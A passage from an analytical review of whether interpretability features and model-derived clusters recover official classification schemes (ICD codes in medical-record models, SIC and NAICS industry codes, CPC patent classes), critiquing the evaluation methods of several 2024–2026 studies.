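A feature's context can also be misleading. If a reflux feature is often active in patients with gastritis, the model may have a concept that links the two diseases. But many people with reflux may also have gastritis, in which case any reflux feature would show the same pattern. Antal and colleagues therefore compare each feature's context with the context expected from its diagnoses alone.

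They call the sum of a feature's activation strengths its activation mass. Let *π*ₜ be the share of this mass that falls on diagnosis *t*, and *B*ₜ(*b*) the share of all events with diagnosis *t* that occur in context *b*, such as the month of April. The expected share of the feature's mass in that context is

*Q*(*b*) = Σₜ *π*ₜ *B*ₜ(*b*)

Say a feature has 80 percent of its mass on a diagnosis that falls in April 10 percent of the time, and 20 percent on one that falls in April 20 percent of the time. The expected share for April is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. If the observed share, *P*(*b*), is also 0.12, the feature has no April pattern of its own. To compare all months at once, the researchers compute

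½ Σ |*P*(*b*) − *Q*(*b*)|

and subtract the difference that chance would produce in a sample of that size.

By this measure, 12 percent of the 2,037 single-code features differed from expectation by more than 0.10 in timing or patient demographics. So a feature can be active on only one code and still respond more strongly to some patients with that code than to others.

But a large difference from expectation does not make a feature meaningful. Antal and colleagues ran the same analysis on random directions in the model's activations. The median of each feature's largest difference in timing or demographics was 0.44 for the random directions and 0.21 for the SAE. The random directions were much worse in other ways, leaving 67 percent of the variation unexplained and producing rules with a median score of 0.22.

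### Reflux, appendicitis and the first of July

The researchers tested selected features by editing patients' histories and running the model again.

| Feature | Context | Still active after an edit meant to switch it off | Active after an edit meant to switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux with gastritis | 99.6% of mass in patients with gastritis, against 31.2% expected | 68% after deleting earlier gastritis | 98% after inserting earlier gastritis |
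| Appendicitis in the young | Nearly all mass before age 30 | 0% after moving the event to age 60 | 96% after moving the event to age 20 |
| Date of 1 July | 98.6% of mass on diagnoses reported by the volunteers themselves | 0% after moving the event to 15 June | 91% after moving the event to 1 July |

The 68 percent figure for reflux understates the effect because only 42 of the 128 sampled records had an earlier gastritis diagnosis to delete. The other 86 were unchanged. Since 68 percent of 128 is 87, the feature must have stayed active in just one of the 42 changed records.

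This feature is active on 31.0 percent of reflux diagnoses, almost exactly the share expected to occur with gastritis. It works much like a logical "and" between the codes for reflux and gastritis. The model thus distinguishes a combination for which the ICD has no class. But both parts of the combination are ICD classes, and there is no evidence here that reflux with gastritis is a separate disease.

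The appendicitis feature divides a single ICD class by age, although the model has no age input and must infer age from dates. Moving an appendicitis from age 20 to age 60 also moves it forty years later, so the edits don't fully separate age from era. Many of the volunteers were young long before hospitals kept electronic records, so the feature might partly reflect how such old events reached the database.

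Antal and colleagues attribute the 1 July feature to imputed dates, which the database fills in when the exact day is unknown. The model never received the source of a diagnosis as an input, but the date indicates it. A researcher who didn't know about the imputed dates might mistake the feature for a group of summer illnesses that the ICD had missed.

Another feature is active mostly on asthma, especially in April and May. That could well be a real seasonal pattern, since pollen sets off asthma in some people. An auditor can't distinguish it from the 1 July pattern by the dates alone, and has to find out how the dates got into the records.

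Recording habits can also affect predictions. The researchers used the model's representations to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, which they inferred from prescriptions. The ten inputs they selected to explain the classifier included anxiety, obesity, a feature for diagnoses recorded mostly in primary care, and one for events dated between 1997 and 2005.

### Steering and repeated runs

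Editing a history shows what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Antal and colleagues hid a diagnosis and added a feature's direction to the model's activations at the hidden position. Adding the directions for asthma, reflux and appendicitis raised the model's scores for those diseases, and subtracting them lowered the scores. But adding them also raised the scores when the hidden event was a different diagnosis. And because the features were already inactive at the hidden positions, subtracting a direction didn't remove an active feature. The results suggest that the reflux direction raises the score for reflux in general, but they don't show that the model uses the combination of reflux and gastritis to predict anything.

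The researchers also trained the SAEs three times on the same model. Of 18,802 features with at least 100 activations, counted separately in each run, 53 percent had a counterpart in another run and 37 percent recurred in all three. When each set of matching features is counted once, 30 percent of the 12,597 sets appeared in more than one run. The researchers matched features on the similarity of their diagnoses and contexts as well as their directions, so the 53 percent is not comparable with the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found in a language model.

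Single-code features were the most stable, with 77 percent recurring. An auditor who keeps only stable features, usually a sensible precaution, will therefore keep a larger share of the features whose agreement with the ICD is circular than of the other features. All five features that the researchers chose to illustrate their catalogue, including the one for reflux with gastritis, recurred in every run, so some of the more informative features are stable too.

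### A model that also reads tests and drugs

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a model called FlatASCEND, which reads laboratory results and drugs as well as diagnoses and predicts the next event. It has 14.5 million parameters. A laboratory result enters the model as a test and a level, such as sodium in the middle fifth of values. The researchers trained SAEs at ten depths and found that the features covered more and more kinds of event on the way up. These are the results for a set of outpatient records:

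| | Input layer | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on one kind of event only | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average kinds of event per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features limited to one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Features that recur across three runs | 42% | 21% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from input codes to clinical concepts. The deeper features are less circular than single-code detectors, but a feature that covers 30 kinds of event could represent a concept or an arbitrary mix. They report that 92 percent of the features at layer 6 have more than half of their activations in a single category, but these categories are only coarse types, such as laboratory result, medication or diagnosis. If 70 percent of the events in the records were laboratory results, a feature active on a random selection of events would also meet this threshold. Comparing each feature with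 the overall mix of events, as in TRAIL-UKB, would show how many of these features are more concentrated in one category than that mix explains.

Some individual features do look clinical. One is active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. The feature groups these drugs by the situation in which doctors use them, whereas a scheme that sorts drugs by type would separate them. The researchers chose such examples for their high category scores and warn that individual features may not reappear in another run.

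They also tried to show that features affect the model's predictions. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, so they removed or weakened features for high INR and checked whether the model still linked the two. In all four experiments, the effect stayed within the range for random features.

### Supplying the hierarchy on purpose

Many developers want a medical model to follow the ICD, whether or not this spoils a later audit, because detailed codes are often rare and a model given a code's broader class can use what it has learned from related codes. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. One model, HICD-BERT, adds vectors for the first one, two and three characters of each code. The other, HICD-Graph, links codes that often occur together and links each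 code to its chapter, block and two-character prefix.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For the last two rows, the researchers trained the models on MIMIC-IV and then fitted only a final classifier to eICU, a database from over 200 other US hospitals.

| Model and task | No hierarchy | Best version | Levels in the best version |
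|---|---|---|---|
| HICD-BERT, readmission within 30 days | 0.681 | 0.692 | All three |
| HICD-Graph, readmission within 30 days | 0.699 | 0.711 | All three |
| HICD-BERT, next admission an emergency | 0.768 | 0.794 | Three characters |
| HICD-Graph, next admission an emergency | 0.750 | 0.758 | Block and two characters |
| HICD-BERT, return to intensive care (eICU) | 0.565 | 0.571 | One character |
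| HICD-Graph, return to intensive care (eICU) | 0.565 | 0.587 | All three |

The hierarchy helped in 26 of 28 comparisons on MIMIC-IV, but the gains were small. Six of seven versions of HICD-Graph improved significantly on the other hospitals' records, but only one version of HICD-BERT did. Thukral and colleagues compared each version with a model that had no hierarchy, not one with a shuffled hierarchy, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the ICD's particular groups.

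Most of HICD-BERT's gain on MIMIC-IV came from the three-character category. On readmission, this level alone reached 0.6921, compared with 0.6923 for all three levels. That may explain why the hierarchy made no difference in TRAIL-UKB. The TRAIL-UKB model already takes three-character codes as input, so the hierarchy adds only blocks and chapters.

A code prefix can improve a model's predictions without corresponding to an ICD class. For example, K31 (other diseases of the stomach and duodenum) and K35 (acute appendicitis) share the prefix K3 but belong to different blocks. Better predictions with two-character prefixes are therefore not evidence that the ICD divides diseases correctly at that level.

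Thukral and colleagues also report that the hierarchy strengthened "clinically meaningful" similarity in HICD-Graph. Average cosine similarity between codes with the same two-character prefix rose from 0.286 to 0.357, but this check is circular because the researchers had linked these codes through their shared prefix. Similarity between codes with different prefixes in the same chapter rose slightly more, from 0.267 to 0.344, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.019 to 0.013. The hierarchy made codes within a chapter more similar without separating its subgroups more clearly.

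Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, build the hierarchy into each code's representation. They use BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles, to turn the descriptions of a code and each class above it into five vectors, which they add together. The sum for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, for instance, includes the vectors for type 2 diabetes and endocrine disease. Clusters of the summed vectors had an NMI of 0.77 with the major disease categories, compared with 0.39 for BioBERT's vectors for the codes alone.

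Much of this increase follows from the method, since all codes in a major category now share at least one of their five vectors. The categories come from the Clinical Classifications Software, a separate system for grouping ICD codes, so the 0.77 measures agreement with that system, not with the ICD chapters.

Song and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where the answer isn't a position in the hierarchy. F1 for matching diagnoses with drugs rose from 52.9 to 57.0 percent. AUROC for death within 90 days of discharge rose from 86.1 to 87.4 percent, with standard errors of about one point on each figure. The improvement was clearer for rarely prescribed drugs, where the share of correct drugs among the top 15 suggestions rose from 37.6 to 41.4 percent. This fits the idea that a hierarchy helps most where data are scarce. NMI nearly doubled while predictions of death barely changed, so the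 vectors' information about patients increased much less than the rise in NMI suggests.

### Training features to match given classes

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and train the SAE to match a scheme. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNSAE*, reserve one feature for each class and leave thousands of others free. After training the SAE in the usual way, they add penalties for activating the wrong reserved feature and for letting the free features carry the same information. A further penalty makes the reserved features useful for predicting the answer.

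They tested this on GPT-2 with questions about 1,000 invented people. The classes were six kinds of fact, such as birth city, university and employer. At layer 6, the feature reserved for the correct class was the most active for every training question and for 91 percent of questions with new wording. The new questions were about the same people, so the test covers new phrasing rather than new facts.

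The researchers also tried to make the model give a different kind of fact from the one requested. When a question asked for someone's birth date, they turned up the feature for university and counted a success if GPT-2 named that person's university. This worked 85 percent of the time at a suitable strength, but only 23 percent at five times that strength. Many of the failed answers were still of the right kind, such as the name of a different university. The reserved features therefore affect what the model produces. But Yang and colleagues tested at most 20 classes, in a small model with artificial data, while TRAIL-UKB's list of codes is over 50 times as long.

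*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for images that handles many more classes and lets them share features. The researchers applied it to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using embeddings from the image model CLIP. During training, the SAE also learns a table of which features belong to which classes. The researchers then built a second table from images the SAE had not seen and compared the two. The average cosine similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.02 when the class labels were shuffled, so the method doesn't produce this agreement for arbitrary classes.

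ClasSAE explained less of the variation in the embeddings than a similar SAE trained without labels, 93.4 percent against 97.3 percent. The labels also helped less than the average similarity of 0.82 suggests. A basic SAE trained without labels had a lower average, 0.56, but a slightly higher median, 0.85 against 0.83. When Stępień and colleagues used the features and the table to classify new images, the basic SAE was right 76 percent of the time and the main version of ClasSAE 75 percent, although two other versions reached 79 and 80 percent. Much of the class structure was evidently in CLIP's embeddings already, and training with labels mostly made it easier to locate.

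### Tests that remain

A close match with a classification scheme is unsurprising if that scheme helped shape the model or SAE. Tests with new items and shuffled labels, as in ClasSAE, can still rule out memorization and show that the classes correspond to something in the data, but they can't show that the model would have formed these classes by itself.

Outcomes outside the scheme give more independent evidence, provided they don't leak into the input. Sainsbury and colleagues used SAE features to predict deaths in hospital. With complete records from MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.997, but complete records include events such as the withdrawal of treatment, which practically reveal the outcome. With only the first 48 hours of records, it fell to 0.836. The SAE features may be easier to interpret, but the model's original activations (0.914) and a simple count of events (0.864) both predicted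 death better on the same task.

Genes are further removed from the ICD than hospital outcomes are. Antal and colleagues gave their model no genetic data, yet a feature for psoriasis was associated with variants near a gene already known to affect psoriasis risk. Any feature that is active on psoriasis would pick out people with those variants, so the researchers compared how common each variant was among a feature's activations with how common the feature's diagnoses alone would make it. Many associations were close to that expectation, but some exceeded it and might be worth further study.

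An auditor can also withhold part of the scheme from the model. TRAIL-UKB's model received only K21, but the full ICD-10 divides reflux into K21.0, with inflammation of the oesophagus, and K21.9, without it. If the model's reflux features separated these two groups of patients, the model would have recovered a medical distinction that its input did not contain. The auditor could check how much the model contributed by trying to separate the same patients using only counts of the other codes in their histories.

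## Industry codes: company descriptions and an outdated scheme

Large US companies describe their business in an annual report to the SEC, which also assigns each company one SIC code. Researchers can have a language model read the descriptions, group similar companies and compare the groups with the official ones. Where the two differ, stock returns can provide evidence that comes from neither the model nor the scheme. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) used stock returns to see which groups contain companies whose shares rise and fall together.

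### From annual reports to clusters

Molinari and colleagues started with 220,275 reports and kept 27,888 from the years 1996 to 2020, or about 1,100 a year. They dropped reports without a usable description or share price, reports too long for the model, and companies with less than five years of data. They ran the rest through the language model Llama 3.1 8B and used an existing SAE to convert the activations at a late layer into 131,072 features. For each word or part of a word, the SAE keeps only the 128 most active features. They then added up each feature's values over the whole description, which gave one list of numbers per company, however long the text.

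The researchers compressed these lists and measured the angle between every pair of companies in the same year. They joined all the companies in a network with the smallest possible total distance and cut every link longer than a chosen threshold. Companies that remain connected form a cluster. A lower threshold produces smaller, tighter clusters and leaves more companies on their own.

To score a grouping, they correlated the monthly stock returns of companies in the same cluster:

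score = average over clusters of [average *ρ*(*a*, *b*) over pairs of companies in the cluster]

The correlation *ρ* is 1 if two shares move perfectly together and 0 if their movements are unrelated. The published formula divides by the number of companies instead of the number of pairs, but the result for all companies together, 0.161, makes sense only as an average over pairs. The last column of the table comes from a separate trading test.

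| Grouping | Mean correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAE clusters, one threshold for all years | 0.359 | 12.18 |
| SAE clusters, new threshold each year | 0.385 | 9.69 |
| Embeddings from PaLM-gecko | 0.219 | 10.57 |
| Embeddings from SBERT | 0.219 | 7.69 |
| Embeddings from BERT | 0.198 | 7.58 |
| Four-digit SIC codes | 0.231 | 9.70 |
| 12 broad SIC groups | 0.187 | 7.58 |
| All companies together | 0.161 | – |

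The SAE clusters beat the figure for all companies by 0.198, nearly three times the SIC's margin of 0.070.

### How much of the lead comes from the method

Finer groups tend to score higher on this measure. The two SIC rows use the same codes for the same companies, and the more detailed one scores higher. This makes the comparison with embeddings hard to interpret, because Molinari and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm for the embeddings, which produced 10 clusters for BERT, 27 for PaLM-gecko and 49 for SBERT. With 10 clusters, BERT did about as well as the SIC with 12 groups. The SAE's lead over embeddings could therefore come from the clustering algorithm, and the researchers suggest trying another in future work.

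Cluster size is a weaker explanation for the SAE method's lead over four-digit SIC codes, because many of those codes probably covered only a few companies each. But the SIC has to assign every company a code, while the SAE method can leave difficult companies ungrouped. The score also gives every cluster the same weight. If one cluster has two companies with a correlation of 0.8 and another has 98 companies with an average correlation of 0.2, the score is 0.50. Weighted by the number of companies, it would be 0.21. A method that found a few near-identical pairs could therefore score well while revealing little about most companies. Molinari and colleagues don't report their cluster sizes or how they counted ungrouped companies.

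They also chose the threshold that gave the highest correlations in parts of the same data. They tuned the embedding clusters on this measure too, but the SIC codes were fixed. Each correlation uses only the 12 monthly returns of one year. With so few returns, two unrelated companies will often show a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance. A search for the best threshold can pick up some of this noise.

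The version with a new threshold each year addresses the tuning problem, because the researchers chose each threshold using only the previous five years. Its mean correlation from 2001 on was 0.385, or 0.391 according to their appendix. This average leaves out 1996 to 2000 and includes 2020, when the pandemic made most shares move together, so it isn't strictly comparable with the SIC's 0.231. But the yearly figures mostly stayed between 0.30 and 0.46, so the choice of years is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

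It would still help to compare the methods at the same level of detail. An auditor could count the pairs of companies that share a four-digit SIC code in a given year, take that many of the closest pairs from the SAE and from each embedding, and compare the average correlations. This would require no clustering algorithm or threshold. Shuffling companies among the clusters wouldn't put the methods at the same level of detail, because random groups of any size have an average correlation of about 0.161.

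### The trading test

Molinari and colleagues also simulated pairs trading, a strategy that bets that two shares will return to their usual relationship after drifting apart. Within each cluster, they looked for pairs whose returns had a correlation above 0.95 from 2002 to 2013 and whose prices passed a statistical test for a stable long-run relationship. They simulated trades in these pairs from 2014 to 2020. The Sharpe ratio measures profit above what a safe investment would earn, relative to how much that profit varies.

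The SAE clusters with a single threshold had the highest ratio, 12.18. With a new threshold each year, the ratio fell to 9.69, about the same as the SIC's 9.70 and below PaLM-gecko's 10.57. Unlike its advantage in correlation, the SAE's advantage in trading therefore depends on how the researchers set the threshold.

All of these ratios are far too high for real trading, where a fund that sustained a ratio of 2 would be doing very well. The simulation has no transaction costs and leaves out companies that had dropped off the stock exchange, although a bet on a pair can lose a lot of money when one of the companies fails. Even the 12 broad SIC groups reached 7.58, so most of the simulated profit probably comes from these assumptions and the strict selection of pairs. Molinari and colleagues themselves advise caution about the ratios.

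### What stock returns can validate

Stock returns show whether companies respond to the same economic forces, which depends only partly on their industry. Two companies' shares may move together because both have large debts or belong to the same stock index. Direct competitors' shares may move apart if one company takes the other's customers. Investors who want to spread risk therefore have some reason to prefer the SAE clusters to SIC codes, but statisticians counting restaurant workers do not.

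A fairer comparison for this purpose would be with the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), a commercial scheme that many investors use. Molinari and colleagues list outperforming GICS among their contributions, but they say elsewhere that they used SIC codes because GICS is proprietary.

Returns are also less independent of the model than they look. Llama was trained on text written after most of these reports, so its activations for a 2005 report could reflect the company's later history.

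The study doesn't establish whether the clusters are industries. Molinari and colleagues removed features one at a time to see which held each cluster together. In the median cluster, 5 percent of the features accounted for half of the effect. If that means 5 percent of the whole dictionary, it is still over 6,500 features. The researchers then had another language model explain a sample of features and tested whether the explanations predicted when each feature was active. The success rate was 62 percent for the average feature, compared with 51 percent for random explanations. It reached 80 percent for the features that mattered in the most clusters, but a feature that matters in almost every cluster is unlikely to explain why a particular group of companies belongs together. An AMI score between the clusters and the SIC codes would be a simple measure of how closely they correspond.

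A method can agree with the SIC to some extent without using a language model. In *Dropping diversity of products of large US firms*, Nambiar, Rubel and colleagues (2021) represented companies in three ways, the simplest of which records only the nouns in a company's description. All three gave companies with the same SIC code a higher average similarity than companies with different codes. Nambiar and colleagues use this to check that a method is plausible, but warn against treating higher agreement as better, since the SIC makes no distinctions among companies that share a code. Molinari and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much better Llama does than a list of nouns.

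### A scheme from 1987

The US government last revised the SIC in 1987, so the scheme has no classes for web search, social networks or video streaming. The SEC has listed Netflix under video tape rental and Amazon under catalog and mail-order houses. The Netflix listing was reasonable when the company sent out discs by post.

The SEC probably keeps the SIC because a rough division of companies is enough for sending filings to the right office. A new scheme would mean recoding every company.

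An old scheme can also distort studies of economic change. Nambiar and colleagues found that the number of SIC codes in use among large US companies outside finance fell from 392 to 263 in about twenty years, which they take as one sign that these companies' products have become less diverse. The scheme's age could explain part of this decline, because classes for declining industries empty out while new kinds of business share the few old classes that roughly fit. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because measures based only on the companies' descriptions also fell, by 8 to almost 30 percent.

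### How NAICS changes

In 1993 the US government set up a committee to design a new industry classification from scratch, and the result was NAICS. The three countries that share it revise it every five years, but agencies take longer to adopt the revisions. The Census Bureau plans to move most of its business surveys from the 2017 edition to the 2022 edition by the end of 2027, by which time another edition should be out.

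The US review for that edition began in December 2024, when OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024) invited proposals. OMB published the committee's recommendations on July 13, 2026, according to NASDA (2026), an association of state agriculture departments. Comments closed on August 12. NASDA and its partners objected that the committee had again refused separate codes for makers of renewable chemicals and biobased products. USWCC's *Take Action*, a campaign page from a chamber of commerce for women-owned businesses, counts 46 industries that the proposal would merge into broader ones and two that it would split.

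Canada is further along. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) announces a new edition for January 2027 and a conversion table early that year. The edition adds industries for electric vehicle batteries, power storage and short-term rentals, among others, and removes the separate classes for asbestos mining, one-hour photofinishing and motels. The agency recognizes that AI is changing data centers quickly, but it has postponed reviewing their class until the next revision, normally due in 2032. A model that distinguishes AI data centers from ordinary web hosting could be more up to date than the scheme for years.

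A newer edition isn't always closer to how the economy works. Asbestos mining still differs from other mining, even if there is too little of it to justify separate statistics. So a model that still distinguishes a class that the new edition has merged with others is not necessarily out of date.

### Testing a model against two editions

If a model's classification of a company doesn't match the company's industry code, the scheme may be outdated or the model may be wrong. An auditor can tell which by scoring the model against an old and a new edition of the scheme and looking separately at the classes that changed.

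The 2017 edition of NAICS, for example, put online and mail-order sellers in a class of their own. The government asked for comments on how to treat online shops before the 2022 revision (OMB, 2021), and the 2022 edition classifies online and mail-order sellers by what they sell. An online bookshop therefore moved to the same class as other bookshops. A model that had always grouped them together would have been wrong by the 2017 edition and right by the 2022 edition.

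The auditor uses the official conversion table to find new codes for companies coded under the old edition. This is straightforward for classes that stayed the same or merged. When a class splits, the table lists several possible new codes, and someone who hasn't seen the model's answer has to read the company's description and choose one.

Suppose an auditor tests three models on 1,000 companies, of which 900 are in classes that stayed the same and 100 are in classes that changed. Each model agrees with the codes for 720 of the 900.

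| Model | Changed classes, old edition | Changed classes, new edition | All companies, old edition | All companies, new edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| B | 75 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| C | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Most of model A's disagreements with the old edition in these classes seem to come from the outdated scheme, because they disappear under the new edition. Model B has probably learned the old classes, perhaps from the many documents that still use them. Model C's answers differ from both editions, so the scheme's age doesn't explain them, and the auditor should check the model and the company labels for errors. The overall scores differ by at most 4.5 points, a gap that would be easy to dismiss.

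Merging classes raises agreement even for a model that has learned nothing about the change. If a model can't distinguish motels from hotels and guesses between them, it will be right about half the time while they are separate and every time once they share a class. Most of the changes in the US proposal for 2027 are mergers, so nearly any model would agree better with the new edition. To control for this, the auditor can merge similar classes that the revision left separate and check whether the score rises by the same amount.

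Splits are a harder test, because a model has to make the new distinction to agree with it. The US proposal would split class 516210, for example, which covers streaming services and social networks. An auditor could record how models group these companies now and compare those groupings with the new classes once they are final. Models trained before then couldn't have learned the new classes from the published edition.

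Some revisions change only a class's title, examples or explanations. Statistics Canada calls these "virtual changes", as distinct from "real changes", which affect what belongs in the class. Classes with only virtual changes are a useful control for any method that compares companies with class descriptions. Their members stay the same, so if the model's agreement with these classes changes between editions, the cause is the wording.

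Comparing two editions of NAICS would isolate the effect of age better than comparing the SIC with NAICS. Unlike NAICS, the SIC generally groups companies by what they produce, as Nambiar and colleagues explain, so a model might match NAICS better for reasons unrelated to age. The test also requires the original labels, which are harder to recover where institutions relabel old items after a revision, as patent offices do.

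Molinari and colleagues compared their clusters only with the SIC, so their results can't show whether the SIC did worse because of its age. If it did, the SAE's lead should have grown between 1996 and 2020 and should be largest among new kinds of business. They didn't test for either pattern, but their yearly clusters would make such tests possible.

### One code for a whole company

Even an up-to-date code can describe a company badly. NAICS classifies individual establishments, such as factories, shops or offices, but a report to the SEC describes the whole company. Statistics Canada warns that putting a large, complex company in a single sector "will misrepresent the range of their activities". It considers the broader levels of NAICS more suitable for whole companies, because a broad class is likely to cover more of a company's activities.

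Dong and Quan (2026), in *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing*, give the example of a brewery that makes beer, sells bottles to the public and runs a bar. It could be classified under manufacturing, retail or food services. A model that groups it with restaurants may differ from its official code without being wrong about the business. For such companies, an auditor could accept any of several codes or compare the model's ranking of industries with each company's revenue from each activity.

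### Language models and NAICS codes

Insurers need to know a business's industry to judge its risks, so Dong and Quan tested ways to assign NAICS codes automatically. Their data covered 2,372 businesses with confirmed codes and usable descriptions. One method used a small embedding model to compare words about each business with words from the official class descriptions. They also asked the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, for the three most likely codes, with and without relevant extracts from the NAICS manual. The table shows how often the first choice was correct.

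| Level of NAICS | Embedding comparison | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 with extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (20 sectors) | 53% | 23% | 17% |
| Four digits (308 industry groups) | 31% | 8% | 30% |
| Six digits (1,012 industries) | 21% | 3% | 25% |

Dong and Quan conclude that general language models do poorly at this task without extra help. But the two-digit score for DeepSeek-R1 with extracts mostly reflects the format of its answers. The first two digits of a NAICS code identify the sector, so a model that gets the six-digit code right for 25 percent of businesses also gets the sector right for at least that many. The researchers found that the extracts led the model to give six-digit codes when asked for two digits. They counted these answers as errors, although they could have kept the first two digits. The model also sometimes named an industry in words, which they also counted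 as wrong.

The embedding method had two advantages. It chose from the official list, so it couldn't produce an invalid code, and the researchers picked its settings by their accuracy on the same labels they used to score it. Accuracy at six digits rose from 21 to 81 percent when a language model wrote the descriptions from the official NAICS text. Dong and Quan acknowledge that writing them this way reveals the answer.

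The task is difficult even for a specialized system. The Census Bureau's BEACON, which helps businesses choose their own code, was trained on 4.3 million examples and ranks the right six-digit code first only 41.5 percent of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 also gave the sector codes 17, 59 and 70, none of which exist in NAICS. All three are valid major groups in the SIC, where they stand for specialist building trades, miscellaneous retail, and hotels and other lodging. The model may have mixed up the two schemes, since its training data probably included many documents that use SIC codes. But the match is weak evidence for this. According to Nambiar and colleagues, the SIC has 83 major groups, which take up most of the 99 numbers from 01 to 99. Three different numbers picked at random would all be valid more than half the time.

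Dong and Quan have another explanation. They found that the model often got stuck in repetitive reasoning about the order of codes and the number of digits. Knowing which businesses received the three invalid codes would help decide between the explanations, but they don't report this. If the model gave 70 to hotels and 17 to plumbers, it identified the businesses correctly but used codes from the wrong scheme, the SIC. If it gave 70 to plumbers, confusion with the SIC would be much less likely.

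### Uneven detail

NAICS divides some parts of the economy much more finely than others. *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* (Xu and Quispe, 2026) labels software projects on GitHub using a list of 1,029 NAICS industry names, of which 346 are for manufacturing and only 14 are for utilities.

Xu and Quispe's method searches for projects similar to each name, so at 20 results per name, manufacturing would get 6,920 results and utilities 280. They raised the number of results per name for small sectors, which gave utilities 406 results in each of the three regions they covered, but manufacturing still had 17 times as many. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judge whether each project served the sector. The final dataset has 414 projects for utilities and 311 for manufacturing, so the number of classes in a sector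 was evidently a poor guide to the number of relevant projects.

Any score that averages over classes reflects this imbalance. On Xu and Quispe's list, manufacturing would account for a third of the score even if few of the companies tested were manufacturers. Uneven detail also affects Nambiar and colleagues' measure of the distance between two companies, because it counts the SIC codes under their closest shared group. An auditor can limit both problems by reporting results for each sector and weighting them by the number of companies.

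A model's own groups can be uneven too. In an earlier project, Quan and other researchers sorted 13,287 business labels into 24 clusters of word embeddings. All hotels, from one to five stars, shared a cluster, although their insurance risks may differ greatly. "AC Service & Repair" and "AC Service & Repairs" fell into different clusters because of a single letter.

Insurance claims are an outside test of whether finer distinctions are useful. Dong and Quan replaced the 24 clusters with 24 numbers from a newer embedding model, which can represent small differences between businesses. The average error in predicted claims on new data fell by only 0.3 percent, partly because the prediction model already had 537 other facts about each business. The finer version did better on small claims and slightly worse on large ones.

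## Patent classes: legal categories and technical similarity

Patent examiners list the earlier documents that bear on each invention, and these citations provide a more direct outside check than stock returns or insurance claims do. When a model places two patents from different classes close together, the citations can help show whether it has found a real technical connection or made a mistake.

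### Classes for searching

Examiners need to find earlier inventions, so a useful class groups patents that solve the same technical problem, even for unrelated customers. In the 19th century, the US patent office had separate classes for cooling beer and cooling milk. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, describe how the office later moved to classes based on function, which put both kinds of cooler under heat exchange. One subclass for dispensing liquids contained a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. A language model could easily separate those two because their descriptions share little vocabulary, but an examiner looking for ways to squirt a liquid would want to see both.

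The CPC has since replaced that scheme for most purposes. Patents often carry several CPC codes, partly because US examiners also classify any component of an invention that is new and non-obvious in itself, according to *Approach to classification in CPC* (2022), a section of the US examiners' manual (MPEP). In some areas they classify several aspects of the same invention to make searching more efficient. European examiners distinguish codes for the invention itself from codes for additional information, and put the code that best identifies the invention first, according to the EPO's *Preclassification, IPC and CPC classification of European patent applications*.

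In the sample of computing patents discussed next, the average patent has 2.26 codes, so keeping only each patent's first code would discard more than half of the codes.

### Neighbors in curved space

In *Benchmarking Embedding Geometries and Clustering Algorithms for Unsupervised Patent Claim Classification*, Subramanian, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) wanted to find relevant patents that an examiner would miss by searching only one class. They converted the text of 45,000 US patents on AI, general data processing and business software into embeddings of 384 numbers each, then trained autoencoders, networks that compress each embedding into a much shorter list of numbers and learn to rebuild the original from it. The models were not given the patents' Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) codes.

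One version arranged the compressed patents in flat (Euclidean) space, and the other used hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which room grows exponentially with distance from the center. A tree that keeps branching soon gets crowded in flat space but fits in hyperbolic space, so the researchers expected the hyperbolic version to suit technology, where broad fields divide into narrower ones.

They compared the models in two ways. They clustered the patents and computed NMI, the score for how much one grouping reveals about another, between the clusters and the detailed CPC codes. They also took 3,000 patents, found the ten nearest neighbors of each, and counted how many were outside the patent's own CPC subclass. For the hyperbolic model this was 18.8 percent of neighbors, compared with 12.3 percent for the Euclidean one. NMI went the other way:

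| Method | NMI with detailed CPC codes |
|---|---|
| BERTopic, a clustering method that left out about half of the patents | 0.611 |
| Original embeddings, clustered directly | 0.377 |
| Original embeddings placed in hyperbolic space, no training | 0.351 |
| Euclidean autoencoder | 0.321 |
| LDA, a topic model based on word counts | 0.278 |
| Hyperbolic autoencoder | 0.239 |

Subramanian and colleagues consider the hyperbolic model's low NMI a good sign. They argue that the CPC is a legal and administrative scheme rather than a measure of technical similarity, so a model that organizes patents by technique should group them differently. On this view, the low NMI and the extra neighbors from other classes both measure the model's success at organizing patents by technique.

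### A random model would do better

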